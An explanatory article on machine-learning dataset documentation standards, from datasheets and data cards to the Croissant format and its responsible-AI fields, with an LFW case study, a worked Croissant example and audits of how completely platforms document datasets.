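# Metadata standards for machine learning datasets: responsible-AI fields, slow adoption and the cost of documenting older datasets

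## What dataset metadata is and where the standards came from

Dataset metadata is structured information about a dataset, such as its licence, the layout of its files or how its makers collected it. People in machine learning often train and test models on datasets that somebody else made, and they need metadata to judge whether a dataset suits their task. Since 2018 researchers have proposed several metadata standards. The earliest were written documents that answer a list of questions. Machine-readable formats followed, chiefly Croissant, which MLCommons, a consortium from industry and academia, published in 2024.

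Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a well-known dataset, predates all of these standards. Gary Huang and three colleagues, most of them at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, released it in October 2007 for testing whether software can tell if two photographs show the same person. It contains 13,233 images of 5,749 people, according to its home page. The download consists of a compressed folder of photographs, with a person's name in each file name, and text files that list which pairs to compare. Users cannot tell from these files alone who attached the names, where the photographs came from, what licence covers them or which tasks the collection is unsuitable for.

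More than ten years after Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) was released, *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020) pieced together some of the missing details from published sources. An operator had taken the names from news captions. The photographs came from an earlier collection that Tamara Berg had gathered from news sites using software. The dataset has no licence, only a request to cite the original report, and the newspapers hold the copyright. The people pictured did not consent. The datasheet gives "Unknown" for whether anyone notified them and whether an ethics board reviewed the project. Gebru and colleagues chose LFW largely because its makers' documentation was exemplary, so even one of the better-documented datasets of its time had these gaps.

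LFW's makers added a warning about its use in 2019, some twelve years after the release, according to *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020). The warning says that LFW contains few children, no babies and relatively few women, and that it was published for research, not for vetting commercial software. By then the dataset had already spread. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) analysed nearly 1,000 papers that cite LFW or one of two other face and person datasets, and named unclear licences and derivative datasets among the sources of ethical problems. At least 20 newer datasets include and extend LFW's images, according to Princeton CITP's *How the National AI Research Resource can steward the datasets it hosts*, and each inherits its lack of a licence. This can affect users immediately, because simply downloading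 some datasets can create legal liability, as *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) warns.

### Three layers of metadata

Descriptive metadata covers a dataset's name, makers, release date and licence. Anyone who can find the dataset's web page or paper can usually copy these details from it. A missing licence is an exception because only the rights holder can grant one, so someone documenting LFW today can only record that it has none.

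Structural metadata covers files, formats, columns and the splits between training and test data. Anyone who has the files can see most of it, and a program can extract much of it by counting and measuring. But *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (Holland, Hosny and colleagues, 2018) points out that comma-separated files, the most common format for exchanging tables, don't describe how to interpret their values. A program can report that a column holds the numbers 1 to 5, but it takes someone who knows the dataset to explain that 5 means "refused to answer".

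Contextual metadata covers why and how the makers collected the data, who annotated it, what biases and sensitive content it has, and what it is for. *Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) distinguishes observable aspects of a dataset, such as its attributes, from unobservable ones, such as its intended uses. Unobservable context shapes the data, but nobody can infer it from the data.

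A dataset's makers are the natural source for this layer, but even they may not have all the information. *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) documented a set of hate-speech labels for about 19,000 tweets with help from its creator, Zeerak Waseem. Waseem could give the age range, gender, ethnicity, native language and income class of the 16 expert annotators. For the 1,065 crowdworkers who also labelled tweets, only country of residence was available. Outsiders can sometimes measure some of the context years later. In 2014, two researchers at Michigan State University had three crowdworkers judge the age, gender and race of each face in LFW. The results were 77.5% male and 83.5% White. Such measurements can't establish whether the people in the photographs received notice.

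### The written proposals

Three proposals appeared in 2018. Bender and Friedman's *data statement* is for datasets of speech and writing. In it, the dataset's makers explain why they chose the texts and describe the language and dialect, the speakers and annotators (age, gender, ethnicity, native language, socioeconomic status), the situation in which people spoke or wrote, the genre, and the recording quality. A dataset assembled from older ones should include the older datasets' statements as an appendix. The long form is for the paper that introduces a dataset, and a summary of 60 to 100 words is for every later paper that uses it. To show the need for such statements, Bender and Friedman cite surveys of two conferences in which between 33% and 81% of papers did not name the language studied.

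Gebru and colleagues first circulated their proposal for the *datasheet*, which applies to any kind of data, in March 2018 and published the final version in 2021. They borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet that describes its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. A datasheet consists of about fifty questions in seven groups, arranged in the order in which people make and release a dataset.

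| Question group | One of its questions | Answer in the LFW datasheet |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | For what purpose did the makers create it? | Face recognition in uncontrolled conditions |
| Composition | Does it contain errors? | Yes, a small number of wrong labels |
| Collection process | Over what period did collection run? | Unknown |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | Did the makers keep the raw data? | Yes |
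| Uses | Could its composition lead to harm in future uses? | Minimal risk, because the data was already public |
| Distribution | Do third parties restrict its use? | No fees or restrictions |
| Maintenance | Can others extend it? | Unknown |

These answers include both facts and judgements. The answer on harm is open to dispute, since the same datasheet ends by listing ways the collection is skewed towards men, White people and adults.

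Gebru and colleagues revised the questions for about a year, partly by testing them with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to skip legal and ethical questions when these had their own section, so the final version spreads them across the other sections. The wording also discourages yes-or-no answers. Makers should read all the questions before they collect any data, because the main purpose is to make them reflect while they can still change their plans. Gebru and colleagues opposed automating the process for the same reason. They acknowledged that writing a datasheet "will always take time", that organisations will have to change their routines to allow for it, and that the answers may expose the organisation to legal risk.

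Holland and colleagues took a more mechanical approach with their *dataset nutrition label*, which is modelled on the label on packaged food and made up of separate modules. They built a prototype for tables of under 10,000 rows and rated each module by the manual effort it requires. Summary statistics and plots of one variable against another need little. The basic description, the provenance (where the data came from and what people did to it) and the explanations of the variables all need a lot. These early ratings already show the difference in effort between structural metadata and most other metadata.

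Two later proposals came mainly from Google. Over 24 months, Pushkarna and colleagues worked with 12 teams there to write 22 *data cards*, structured summaries that cover 31 aspects of a dataset. They explicitly aimed for consistency so that readers could compare cards. They also brought together 30 experts from across the company, who could name many examples of bad documentation but none of exemplary documentation. The other proposal, *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022), covers only annotation by crowdworkers. Its questions cover the wording of the task, the choice of annotators and platform, analysis, release and maintenance. Díaz and colleagues object to treating annotators as interchangeable. They cite a project on Twitter images and gang violence in Chicago, in which labels from people with ties to the community differed significantly from those of trained graduate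 students in social work. If that holds for other subjective tasks, people who use a dataset need to know who labelled it in order to interpret the labels.

All of these proposals work best when a dataset's makers write the documentation during the project, but LFW and many other datasets are already in use. Bender and Friedman wrote that older datasets "can be retrofitted". *Retrofitting* here means writing standard metadata for a dataset after its release, often without its makers. Bender and Friedman wrote both of their sample statements after the fact, but Waseem supplied the information for one, and Friedman had worked on the other dataset herself. Gebru and colleagues worked from publications, as other researchers later did for BookCorpus, a collection of novels used to train language models. Bender and Friedman expected harder cases, where memories were imperfect and makers could not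 be reached. They thought an incomplete statement would still be worth having, since an explicit "not available" is more useful to a reader than an omission.

### From prose to machine-readable fields

By 2019, documentation templates had little in common. *ABOUT ML* (Raji and Yang, 2019), a project of the non-profit Partnership on AI, found templates ranging from one page to more than ten pages of prose and graphs, with no consensus on what developers should disclose.

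That variety makes prose hard to search. If a company looks for face datasets licensed for commercial use by searching for the word "license", the results will include the LFW datasheet, which contains the word in a sentence saying that there is none. Documents are also hard to compare. One may give annotators' ages, another may call them "students" and a third may omit this information, and a simple program cannot tell a different wording from an omission. It also cannot check whether a document is complete unless a rule specifies what the document must contain. Language models have made it much easier to extract facts from prose, but they still need a common list of facts to look for. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (Jain, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) gives similar reasons for moving to machine-readable metadata: the existing proposals overlapped,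 lacked a standard structure and did not connect to the tools that practitioners use.

A schema is a fixed list of named fields with rules for what each may contain. The most widespread one on the web is schema.org, a shared vocabulary that publishers use to label the contents of a page so that search engines can interpret them. It has a type for datasets, with fields such as name, creator and licence, and Google Dataset Search indexes pages that use it. More than 40 million datasets had schema.org descriptions by March 2024, when Benjelloun and Mattson (2024) announced Croissant, a new metadata format.

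Publishers commonly write schema.org descriptions in JSON-LD. JSON is a plain text format that stores information as pairs of a name and a value, such as "license" and "CC BY 4.0". Two websites can use the same name for different things, so JSON-LD adds a context, which ties each name to an identifier that is unique across the web, so its meaning is the same on every site. Dublin Core's *JSON-LD 1.1*, a short summary of the standard, dates the current version to July 2020. The specification, W3C's *JSON-LD 1.1*, notes that a program can also start at one description and follow links to others on different sites. A program could use such links to trace a dataset built from LFW back to LFW.

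Benjelloun and Mattson note that schema.org was designed to help people find data, and that it lacks fields for much of what machine learning needs, such as training and test sets and the information people need to use data responsibly. Croissant keeps the schema.org fields and adds others for machine learning and responsible use. Its core fields describe a dataset's identity, licence, files and structure. A separate extension holds the responsible-AI (RAI) fields, which cover most of the contextual layer.

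Fixed fields also have drawbacks. A form is quicker to fill in than a datasheet, but it is also easier to fill in without thinking, and Gebru and colleagues wanted datasheets to make dataset creators think. Bender and Friedman wanted data statements to be widely used before anyone standardised them. They imagined a future in which their field's main association proposes a compulsory standard in 2026 and adopts it in 2028. In this scenario, fewer papers from under-represented regions are published because reviewers reject them for missing or insufficient statements, and other researchers stop making new datasets and reuse old ones so that they can copy the statements.

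### Five meanings of adoption

Whether these standards have caught on depends on what one counts. Studies of the subject measure at least five different things.

1. A metadata file exists. Hosting platforms, the sites that store and serve datasets, can produce one without any effort from the makers. Kaggle, Hugging Face and OpenML began to support Croissant on the day of its launch and generate the files automatically. A count of files therefore measures the decisions of a few platforms.

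2. The core fields have values. Platforms can fill many of these from the files and from what the uploader typed in, but a licence still depends on somebody having chosen one.

3. The RAI fields have values. Here a person usually has to write something, and that person may not know the answer. McMillan-Major, Osei and colleagues (2021), in *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models*, who designed the template for Hugging Face's dataset cards (the description pages shown with datasets), noted that the people who add a dataset to the library may not be its makers. They published the template with the words "More Information Needed" already in its sections, as an invitation to contribute. A card can thus have every heading in place and no content, and a careless count will score it as complete.

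4. The values are true. Gebru and colleagues state that a datasheet is not proof of what a dataset contains, and theirs for LFW illustrates the point: it puts the number of people at 5,749 in one answer and at 5,649 in a table. The dataset's home page confirms the first figure. Errors of this sort are easy to catch by counting, whereas a false statement about consent or annotators' pay could stand for years. Values also go out of date when a dataset changes and its documentation does not.

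5. Somebody uses the metadata, for example by rejecting a dataset on account of its stated limits. Food labelling has direct evidence of this kind. Holland and colleagues cite surveys in which more than 80% of consumers reported looking at the nutrition label when choosing food, and about a third had stopped buying a product because of what they read there. For datasets, the equivalent would be a record of choices that somebody made differently after reading a datasheet or filtering on a field, which is much harder to collect than a count of files.

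## What the Croissant format and its responsible-AI extension ask for

MLCommons (2024) published version 1.0 of Croissant on 1 March 2024 and the first version of the responsible-AI extension five days later. Version 1.1 of the core format followed on 29 January 2026. A Croissant description is a JSON-LD file that accompanies a dataset and records where its files are and how to read them. Adding a description doesn't change the data, so anyone can write one for a dataset that is already years old.

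*Croissant: A Metadata Format for ML-Ready Datasets* (Akhtar, Benjelloun and colleagues, 2024) divides the core format into four layers, which cover the dataset as a whole, its files, the records in those files, and what the records mean for machine learning.

### The four layers

The dataset layer consists mostly of schema.org fields. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) requires a name, description, licence, web page, creator, publication date and the Croissant version that the file follows. It also recommends fields such as keywords, a publisher, a version number and the language of the content. Croissant adds some fields of its own, including a preferred citation and a marker for "live" datasets whose content keeps changing, such as a table of share prices that grows every day. The licence requirement is a problem for older datasets that have none, such as LFW.

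The file layer has two building blocks. A `FileObject` is a single file, with its address, format and size. It can also have a checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents. If the file has changed since it was described, the code no longer matches. A `FileSet` is a group of similar files that match a pattern, such as every file ending in ".jpg" inside an archive. Many machine learning datasets are spread over several files. Schema.org alone cannot describe this layout properly, because it treats each download as a complete copy of the dataset in one format.

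The record layer describes how the contents of the files are organised. A record is one item, such as an image or a row of a table, and a `RecordSet` is a collection of records that all have the same fields. Each `Field` has a data type, such as text, whole number, date or image, and a source, which can be a column in a table, the content of a file or part of a file's name. A field can also refer to a field in another record set, as in a relational database, so software can, for example, join a folder of images to a table that describes them.

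The last layer attaches meanings that machine learning software needs. Datasets may use different names for the same portion, such as "train" and "training", so Croissant links each local name to a shared identifier for training, validation or test data. COCO, a collection of photographs with labelled objects, comes in three archives, one for each portion. A Croissant tool can download only the validation archive if that is all a user wants. Other identifiers mark a field as a label (the answer a model should learn to give), or as a box or outline around an object in an image. MLCommons still classes these features as experimental.

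### A worked example

Take an invented dataset, Garden Birds, which a university laboratory released in 2012. It consists of an archive of 6,000 photographs and a table, `labels.csv`, with three columns: the file name, the species, and whether the photograph belongs to the training or the test set. A short conference paper describes the project. This part of its Croissant description covers the files:

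```json
"distribution": [
  { "@type": "cr:FileObject", "@id": "photos.zip",
    "contentUrl": "data/photos.zip",
    "encodingFormat": "application/zip" },
  { "@type": "cr:FileObject", "@id": "labels.csv",
    "contentUrl": "data/labels.csv",
    "encodingFormat": "text/csv" },
  { "@type": "cr:FileSet", "@id": "photo-files",
    "containedIn": { "@id": "photos.zip" },
    "encodingFormat": "image/jpeg", "includes": "*.jpg" }
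]
```

The first two entries are the files that a user downloads, and the third is the set of photographs inside the archive. The records come next. A record set called `labels`, omitted here for length, describes the columns of the table. A second one combines the table with the photographs:

```json
{ "@type": "cr:RecordSet", "@id": "photos",
  "key": { "@id": "photos/file" },
  "field": [
    { "@type": "cr:Field", "@id": "photos/file",
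      "dataType": "sc:Text",
      "source": { "fileSet": { "@id": "photo-files" },
                  "extract": { "fileProperty": "filename" } },
      "references": { "@id": "labels/file" } },
    { "@type": "cr:Field", "@id": "photos/image",
      "dataType": "sc:ImageObject",
      "source": { "fileSet": { "@id": "photo-files" },
                  "extract": { "fileProperty": "content" } } },
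    { "@type": "cr:Field", "@id": "photos/species",
      "dataType": ["sc:Text", "cr:Label"],
      "source": { "@id": "labels/species" } }
  ] }
```

The `references` line ties the name of each photograph to the same name in the table. The last field takes the species from the matching row and marks it as a label. A user can then load the dataset with `mlcroissant`, the Python library that Croissant's developers maintain:

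```python
import mlcroissant as mlc
birds = mlc.Dataset("garden-birds.json")
for record in birds.records(record_set="photos"):
    print(record)
```

The library fetches the two files, opens the archive, keeps the files that end in ".jpg", matches each one to its row and returns the photographs one at a time with their species. Without the description, each user would have to write code for this arrangement of files. TensorFlow Datasets, a library of ready-to-use datasets, can read the same description and prepare the data for TensorFlow, PyTorch or JAX, the main frameworks for training models.

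Someone who didn't make the dataset could write all of this from its files. Mistakes would show up quickly, because a wrong column name makes the loader fail. The loader doesn't use the RAI fields, so a dataset loads just as well if they are empty or false.

### How the RAI vocabulary came about

Jain and colleagues developed the extension in biweekly working sessions with people from various fields. The participants first agreed on five use cases:

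- documenting the life cycle of the data
- documenting how people or software labelled it
- describing datasets that communities build together, such as Wikidata
- evaluating safety and fairness
- complying with regulations such as the European AI Act

They then compared eight existing schemes, including Hugging Face's dataset cards, Kaggle's metadata, the nutrition label, data cards, CrowdWorkSheets and Croissant's own core, to find overlaps and gaps. Next they wrote "competency questions", which people should be able to answer using the finished vocabulary, and based the fields on them. Finally, they tried the fields out on sample datasets.

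MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024) attributes its fields on bias, limitations and social impact to Hugging Face's documentation, and its description of data collection to Kaggle's. It lists two more use cases, traceability and inclusion, which it leaves mainly to later releases.

The responsible-AI extension has 20 fields. Six cover the life cycle of the data, six labelling, four compliance, and four safety and fairness. No field is devoted to consent, ethical review or annotators' pay, all of which appear in some earlier written proposals, but an author can still mention these in a broader field.

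Nineteen of the 20 responsible-AI fields take text, even the one for the number of labels per item, and the other takes dates. Only the field for the type of data collection has a proper list of recommended values. It has 16, including "Surveys", "Web Scraping" and "Others", but authors don't have to use them. None of the 20 fields takes a true or false answer. The minimal RAI set that NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine learning conference, now requires for new datasets includes a true or false field for whether a dataset contains synthetic data, but that field is not in the 2024 specification.

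Free text suits complicated answers but, like other prose, is hard to search. A program can find every dataset with an entry in its bias field, but it can't reliably filter for datasets whose annotators came from more than one country.

A program also can't easily tell whether the text belongs in the field, and several of MLCommons' own examples have text in the wrong place. In its example for ROOTS, a 1.6-terabyte collection of text for training language models, the bias field describes hate-speech ratings and the age groups of raters. The passage is copied word for word from the example for DICES, a small dataset of chatbot conversations. Jain and colleagues reproduced this error in their paper. In two other examples, the field for the type of collection gives the size of the dataset. The example for The Stack, a collection of source code, has a different error. It uses field names that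 are missing from the specification's list, such as `rai:dataCollectionRaw` for `rai:dataCollectionRawData`, so a program that searches for the official name would miss them. The people who designed the vocabulary wrote these examples as models, so busier authors will probably make similar mistakes.

### The RAI fields for the same dataset

The table lists answers the makers of Garden Birds might give. The last column shows where anyone else would have to look for each answer today.

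| Group | Field | Value for Garden Birds | Source for an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life cycle | `dataCollection` | Software downloaded search results for 40 species from a photo-sharing site | Paper |
| | `dataCollectionType` | Web Scraping | Paper |
| | `dataCollectionRawData` | Photographs that members of the site had uploaded | Paper |
| | `dataCollectionMissingData` | 112 photographs have no species | Files |
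| | `dataCollectionTimeframe` | March to May 2011 | Makers only |
| | `dataPreprocessingProtocol` | Removed near-duplicates and resized the rest | Paper |
| Labelling | `dataAnnotationProtocol` | Workers chose one species from a list | Paper |
| | `dataAnnotationPlatform` | Amazon Mechanical Turk | Paper |
| | `annotationsPerItem` | 3 | Paper |
| | `dataAnnotationAnalysis` | Majority answer; workers often confused two kinds of sparrow | Makers only |
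| | `annotatorDemographics` | All lived in the United States; nothing else recorded | Makers only |
| | `machineAnnotationTools` | None | Makers only |
| Compliance | `dataImputationProtocol` | No missing values filled in | Makers only |
| | `dataManipulationProtocol` | A student corrected about 200 labels by hand | Makers only |
| | `dataReleaseMaintenancePlan` | No updates planned | Makers only |
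| | `personalSensitiveInformation` | People appear in 85 photographs; 2,300 files contain map coordinates | Files |
| Safety and fairness | `dataUseCases` | Training and testing software that identifies species | Paper |
| | `dataLimitations` | Adult birds in daylight only | Paper |
| | `dataBiases` | House sparrows make up 11% of the photographs; most coordinates are in North America | Files |
| | `dataSocialImpact` | Could help volunteers count birds; coordinates could reveal where photographers live | Makers only |

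In this example, an outsider could compute three fields from the files and copy nine from the invented paper, but would have to ask the dataset's makers for the other eight. A fuller paper would cover more fields, but even good documentation has gaps, such as the unknown collection period in the LFW datasheet.

Even for the three computable fields, software can supply only some of the information. It can count the 112 photographs without a species, but only the makers can explain that all three workers disagreed about them. It can also find faces and coordinates, but may miss some.

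Negative answers are also difficult to recover. If the paper doesn't mention labelling software, the makers may not have used any, or they may have left it out to save space. An outsider should therefore write "not available" where the makers could have written "none". Social impact is a matter of judgement, so outsiders can write their own assessment. It may even be better informed than one from 2012, but it won't show what the makers considered at the time.

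Some field descriptions also give little guidance. `dataManipulationProtocol` is defined only as a description of the data manipulation process, and MLCommons lists the removal of duplicates under that field in its ROOTS example but under preprocessing in its example for The Stack.

### What hosting platforms can generate

When somebody uploads a dataset to a hosting platform, they enter a name and description and may choose a licence. The platform already has the web address, date and files, and it has to work out the columns and their types to display the data. Hugging Face and OpenML convert most datasets to Parquet, a file format that stores each column's name and type, which translate directly into Croissant fields. According to Akhtar and colleagues, the platforms needed little extra work because they already published schema.org descriptions and mainly had to add fields.

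Other software works similarly. Many open-data portals use CKAN, an open-source system. The Open Data Institute describes a CKAN extension that maps a portal's existing entries to Croissant and lists the column names and types of its tables. An online Croissant editor infers the files and record sets from the user's uploads.

This explains how the number of Croissant files grew so fast. Akhtar and colleagues counted more than 400,000 datasets with Croissant descriptions on Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML in 2024. MLCommons (2026) put the total at 700,000 in February 2026, and the Open Data Institute counts more than 800,000 on Hugging Face alone. The process has limits even for the core fields. Hugging Face produces a Croissant file only for datasets in certain formats, and a platform that lists the uploader as the creator of an older dataset may credit the wrong person.

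The four platforms that NeurIPS recommends (Harvard Dataverse, Kaggle, Hugging Face and OpenML) fill in only the core fields. They could calculate a little of the rest, such as the number of missing values or the balance between categories, and copy any relevant passages from the uploader's dataset card into the RAI fields. They could not fill in the other fields, because neither the files nor the upload form contains the answers.

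NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, an online form for authors, gives an idea of how much is missing. It asks for the platform, worker admission criteria and pay for crowdsourced labels, and the outcome of any ethical review for medical data. On bias, it asks for specifics rather than a general warning. Its example of a good answer is that the annotators were mostly from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, and that most had higher education. Anyone who ran the project would know these things or could look them up, but a platform that received only the finished files can't.

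### What version 1.1 adds

The main additions in Croissant 1.1 concern provenance and terms of use. For provenance it recommends PROV-O, a vocabulary from the web standards body W3C, which describes history in terms of entities (such as files), activities (such as labelling) and agents (people or software). The species field of Garden Birds could include these lines:

```json
"prov:wasGeneratedBy": {
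  "@type": "prov:Activity",
  "prov:label": "Species labelling" },
"prov:wasAttributedTo": {
  "@type": "prov:Agent",
  "prov:label": "Amazon Mechanical Turk workers" }
```

Authors can attach such statements to a whole dataset, a file, a field or a single value. One of the specification's examples links each label to the person who gave it, and takes that person's gender and age from columns in the same table. A program could then compare the answers of older and younger annotators, which it could not do with only a paragraph about demographics. This requires the individual answers, but the makers of Garden Birds kept only the majority answer, so nobody could reconstruct the link from the published files.

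Another PROV-O term, `wasDerivedFrom`, points from a dataset to its source. If every dataset built from LFW had this line, software could find them all and warn their users about problems with the original. Somebody can add the line years later if they know the source, so this kind of provenance is easier to retrofit than most.

Version 1.1 uses two outside vocabularies to describe terms of use. The Data Use Ontology, which comes from genomics, has codes for categories such as "general research use" and "non-commercial use only". ODRL, a W3C standard, describes permissions and restrictions in more detail. A Croissant file only records these terms. The specification leaves the interpretation of outside vocabularies to the software that reads the file, and a program that ignores the terms can still load the data. MLCommons therefore overstates what these additions do when it presents Croissant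 as an "active enforcer of data governance".

The codes are also easy to get wrong. One example in the specification is supposed to permit non-commercial general research, but its code permits health, medical or biomedical use. For an older dataset, an outsider can translate an existing licence into codes but can't set new terms.

The remaining changes mostly concern structure. Authors can describe arrays with several dimensions, attach statistics such as an average to a column, and link a column to an outside definition of its values, such as Wikidata's definition of a city. Common Crawl, a non-profit that collects copies of web pages, has adopted the new version.

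Version 1.1 also changes what the core format and the extension each cover. JoanGi (2025), a GitHub contributor, explained in a December 2025 proposal, which the maintainers accepted, that provenance and usage conditions now belong to the core. The RAI extension would continue as a machine-readable form of data cards and a place to try out new ideas. A reviewer noted that no version 1.1 of the extension existed yet, and an early version of the NeurIPS instructions for 2026 still had authors declare version 1.0. The responsible-AI fields that gained structure are therefore the ones that moved to the core, while bias, limitations and social impact remain free text.

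### How human raters judged the format

Akhtar and colleagues tested Croissant in spring 2024 on ten popular datasets of text, images and audio, including CIFAR-10 and COCO. They recruited nine volunteers from the community developing the format. Three people described each dataset, for a total of 30 descriptions. The volunteers filled in ten core fields and six RAI fields, using the data, the published paper and the dataset's page on Hugging Face, and then rated the experience on scales from 1 to 5.

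The ratings were mostly favourable. For 25 of the 30 descriptions, the rater thought Croissant captured the important information. Raters found the field names intuitive in about 83% of responses and the specification understandable in about 90%. For seven descriptions, however, the rater reported that some fields were redundant or impossible to fill in. Akhtar and colleagues attribute this to RAI fields such as annotator demographics and personal information, for which the information was missing from the documentation or difficult to extract.

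They also measured how closely the three answers to each question matched, using BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 based on shared sequences of words. The average was 0.55 for the core fields they scored and 0.41 for the RAI fields.

| Field | Layer | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Core | 0.74 |
| Language | Core | 0.73 |
| Creator | Core | 0.63 |
| Collection period | RAI | 0.63 |
| Data collection | RAI | 0.41 |
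| Intended uses | RAI | 0.40 |
| Personal or sensitive information | RAI | 0.38 |
| Annotation platform | RAI | 0.32 |
| Publication date | Core | 0.31 |
| Annotator demographics | RAI | 0.29 |
| Publisher | Core | 0.26 |

The gap between core and RAI fields is real, but the lowest score belongs to a core field, the publisher, which raters often confused with the creator. BLEU is also a crude measure, as Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge. It gives lower scores when people word the same answer differently, which affects long text, and most RAI fields call for long text. One rater lowered the agreement for a dataset by pasting in the full text of its licence instead of the licence's name. High agreement does not prove accuracy either, since three people can copy the same mistake, and the study did not compare the answers with a verified set.

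The study's design probably makes Croissant look easier to use than it is. The raters already knew the format, and Akhtar and colleagues call for a follow-up with people who don't. Every dataset had a published paper and a dataset card, which many older datasets lack. The researchers also chose fields that users of a dataset should be able to fill in from such sources, leaving out 14 of the 20 RAI fields. Information for some of the remaining six was still hard to find, so writing a full RAI description of a poorly documented dataset is likely to be considerably harder.

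### Other schemas and what they are for

Most of the alternatives serve different users, and several can exist alongside Croissant. DCAT, the Data Catalog Vocabulary, is a W3C standard for exchanging entries between data catalogues, and its third version became a W3C recommendation in 2024. Jain and colleagues cite the European Union's open data portals, which use DCAT to combine listings from many sources automatically. Users can learn from a DCAT entry that a dataset exists and where to get it, but DCAT was not designed to load images and labels into a training program. CKAN's extension for DCAT also produces Croissant, so a catalogue can publish both formats from one set of entries.

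Data Package, from the Open Knowledge Foundation's Frictionless Data project, describes tables and their columns so that people can exchange them. It is still under active development. *Announcing Data Package v2 Support in Frictionless R and Python Libraries* (Open Knowledge Foundation, 2026) reported in November that the R and Python libraries now support version 2. Data Package overlaps with Croissant's file and record layers, but Croissant covers images, audio and training splits more fully.

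Other projects start from the written datasheet. Microsoft researchers proposed Open Datasheets in 2023 to let publishers of open data produce machine-readable documentation, including responsible-AI information, without writing code. Bridge2AI, a US National Institutes of Health programme that prepares biomedical data for AI, maintains a schema that turns datasheet questions into defined fields. FAIR² builds directly on Croissant and checks a file's responsible-AI fields as well as its core. Work on prose documentation also continues, and in July 2026 the US standards agency NIST issued the first public draft of *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026).

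The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, published provenance standards in 2024 for firms that buy or exchange data. The standards cover a dataset's source, history and permitted uses, and include a field for the location of consent documents. SPDX, a Linux Foundation standard for listing software components, added a dataset profile in version 3.0, also in 2024, so that suppliers can list training data alongside code. The profile's field for sensitive personal information accepts only "yes", "no" or "no assertion". A program can filter on those answers, and someone documenting an older dataset can choose "no assertion" when they don't know.

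## Audits of published datasets: which fields are filled and which are empty

The published counts of Croissant files are inconsistent. MLCommons' total of 700,000 for all platforms is lower than the Open Data Institute's 800,000 for Hugging Face alone. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) cites April 2026 statistics showing over 500,000 public datasets on Hugging Face. A platform can't have more Croissant files than datasets, and growth doesn't explain the difference because the smaller figure is more recent. The Open Data Institute may have included private datasets, but it doesn't explain its method. Totals also go out of date quickly, since people added more than 32,000 datasets a month to Hugging Face in 2025.

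The exact number of metadata files matters little for judging documentation, because the platforms generate most of them and leave the responsible-AI fields empty. Researchers have mostly looked at dataset cards, hosting pages and published papers to find out what dataset creators have documented.

### Dataset cards on Hugging Face

In *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) analysed all 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face as of 16 March 2023. About 58% had a card, but nearly half of the cards were empty, so only 7,433 datasets (31%) had a card with any text. They then used a program to match the headings in these cards to the five sections of Hugging Face's template and check whether text followed each heading.

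| Section of the template | Main contents | Share of cards with text in it |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Information | Curators, licence, citation | 58% |
| Dataset Description | Summary, tasks, languages | 46% |
| Dataset Structure | Examples, columns, splits | 34% |
| Dataset Creation | Sources, annotation, personal information | 15% |
| Considerations for Using the Data | Social impact, biases, limitations | 8% |

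The two emptiest sections are the ones that correspond to most of the RAI fields.

Later papers often cite a more striking number from this study. Arda and colleagues, for example, write that people complete the responsible-AI sections of cards less than 2% of the time. That number comes from a word count of the 100 most downloaded cards, in which Yang and colleagues found that "Considerations for Using the Data" made up 2.1% of the text. In their discussion, they wrote that only about 2% of cards contain the section. This conflicts with their finding that 86% of those 100 cards had text in all five sections, as did even 7.9% of cards for datasets that nobody had downloaded.

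The correct figure is therefore 8% of the cards that have any text. Since most datasets had no such card, this is roughly 2.5% of all datasets on the platform, so the popular claim is nearly right as a share of all datasets. The share of text is a poor measure of neglect because a few sentences can describe a bias, while a list of columns with an example record takes up a lot of space. Where the section existed, it averaged 98 words.

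Documentation was concentrated in the popular datasets. 82 datasets accounted for 80% of all downloads. Datasets with a non-empty card accounted for 95%, so someone who downloaded a dataset in 2023 would usually have found a card, although most datasets had none. This doesn't show that a good card attracts users, because the makers of a successful dataset also have more reason to improve its card.

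Yang and colleagues also had five doctoral students rate 150 randomly chosen cards from 0 to 5. The average score was 2.92 for the dataset description, 1.21 for preprocessing and 1.14 for guidance on use, so even the sections that people fill in are often thin. Hugging Face now has at least twenty times as many datasets as it did then, so these proportions may have changed.

### What four platforms display

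Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, compared Hugging Face with Kaggle, OpenML and the long-established UC Irvine Machine Learning Repository (UCI). They checked the download pages of the 25 most popular datasets in each repository, but not any papers, for about 40 pieces of information based mainly on the datasheet questions. The text appeared online in 2025, but they had presented the study at a conference in 2023, and the data are from before then.

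Very few of the 100 datasets had more than half of the information. The table shows the share of datasets whose pages contained selected items.

| Information | All | Hugging Face | Kaggle | OpenML | UCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier uses and their results | 95% | 92% | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| Licence and terms of use | 79% | 48% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Recommended uses | 62% | 56% | 72% | 64% | 56% |
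| Missing values | 50% | 0% | 12% | 100% | 88% |
| How the makers collected the data | 53% | 52% | 60% | 64% | 36% |
| Cleaning, sampling and labelling | 39% | 32% | 24% | 56% | 44% |
| Collection period | 19% | 4% | 48% | 12% | 12% |
| Who collected the data, and their pay | 8% | 16% | 12% | 0% | 4% |
| Uses to avoid | 2% | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Platforms differ most on items that they can calculate or request in a form. Every OpenML page had a licence and information on missing values, because the site has a place for both. Rondina and colleagues conclude that platforms can do a lot to improve documentation, and the evidence supports this for these items.

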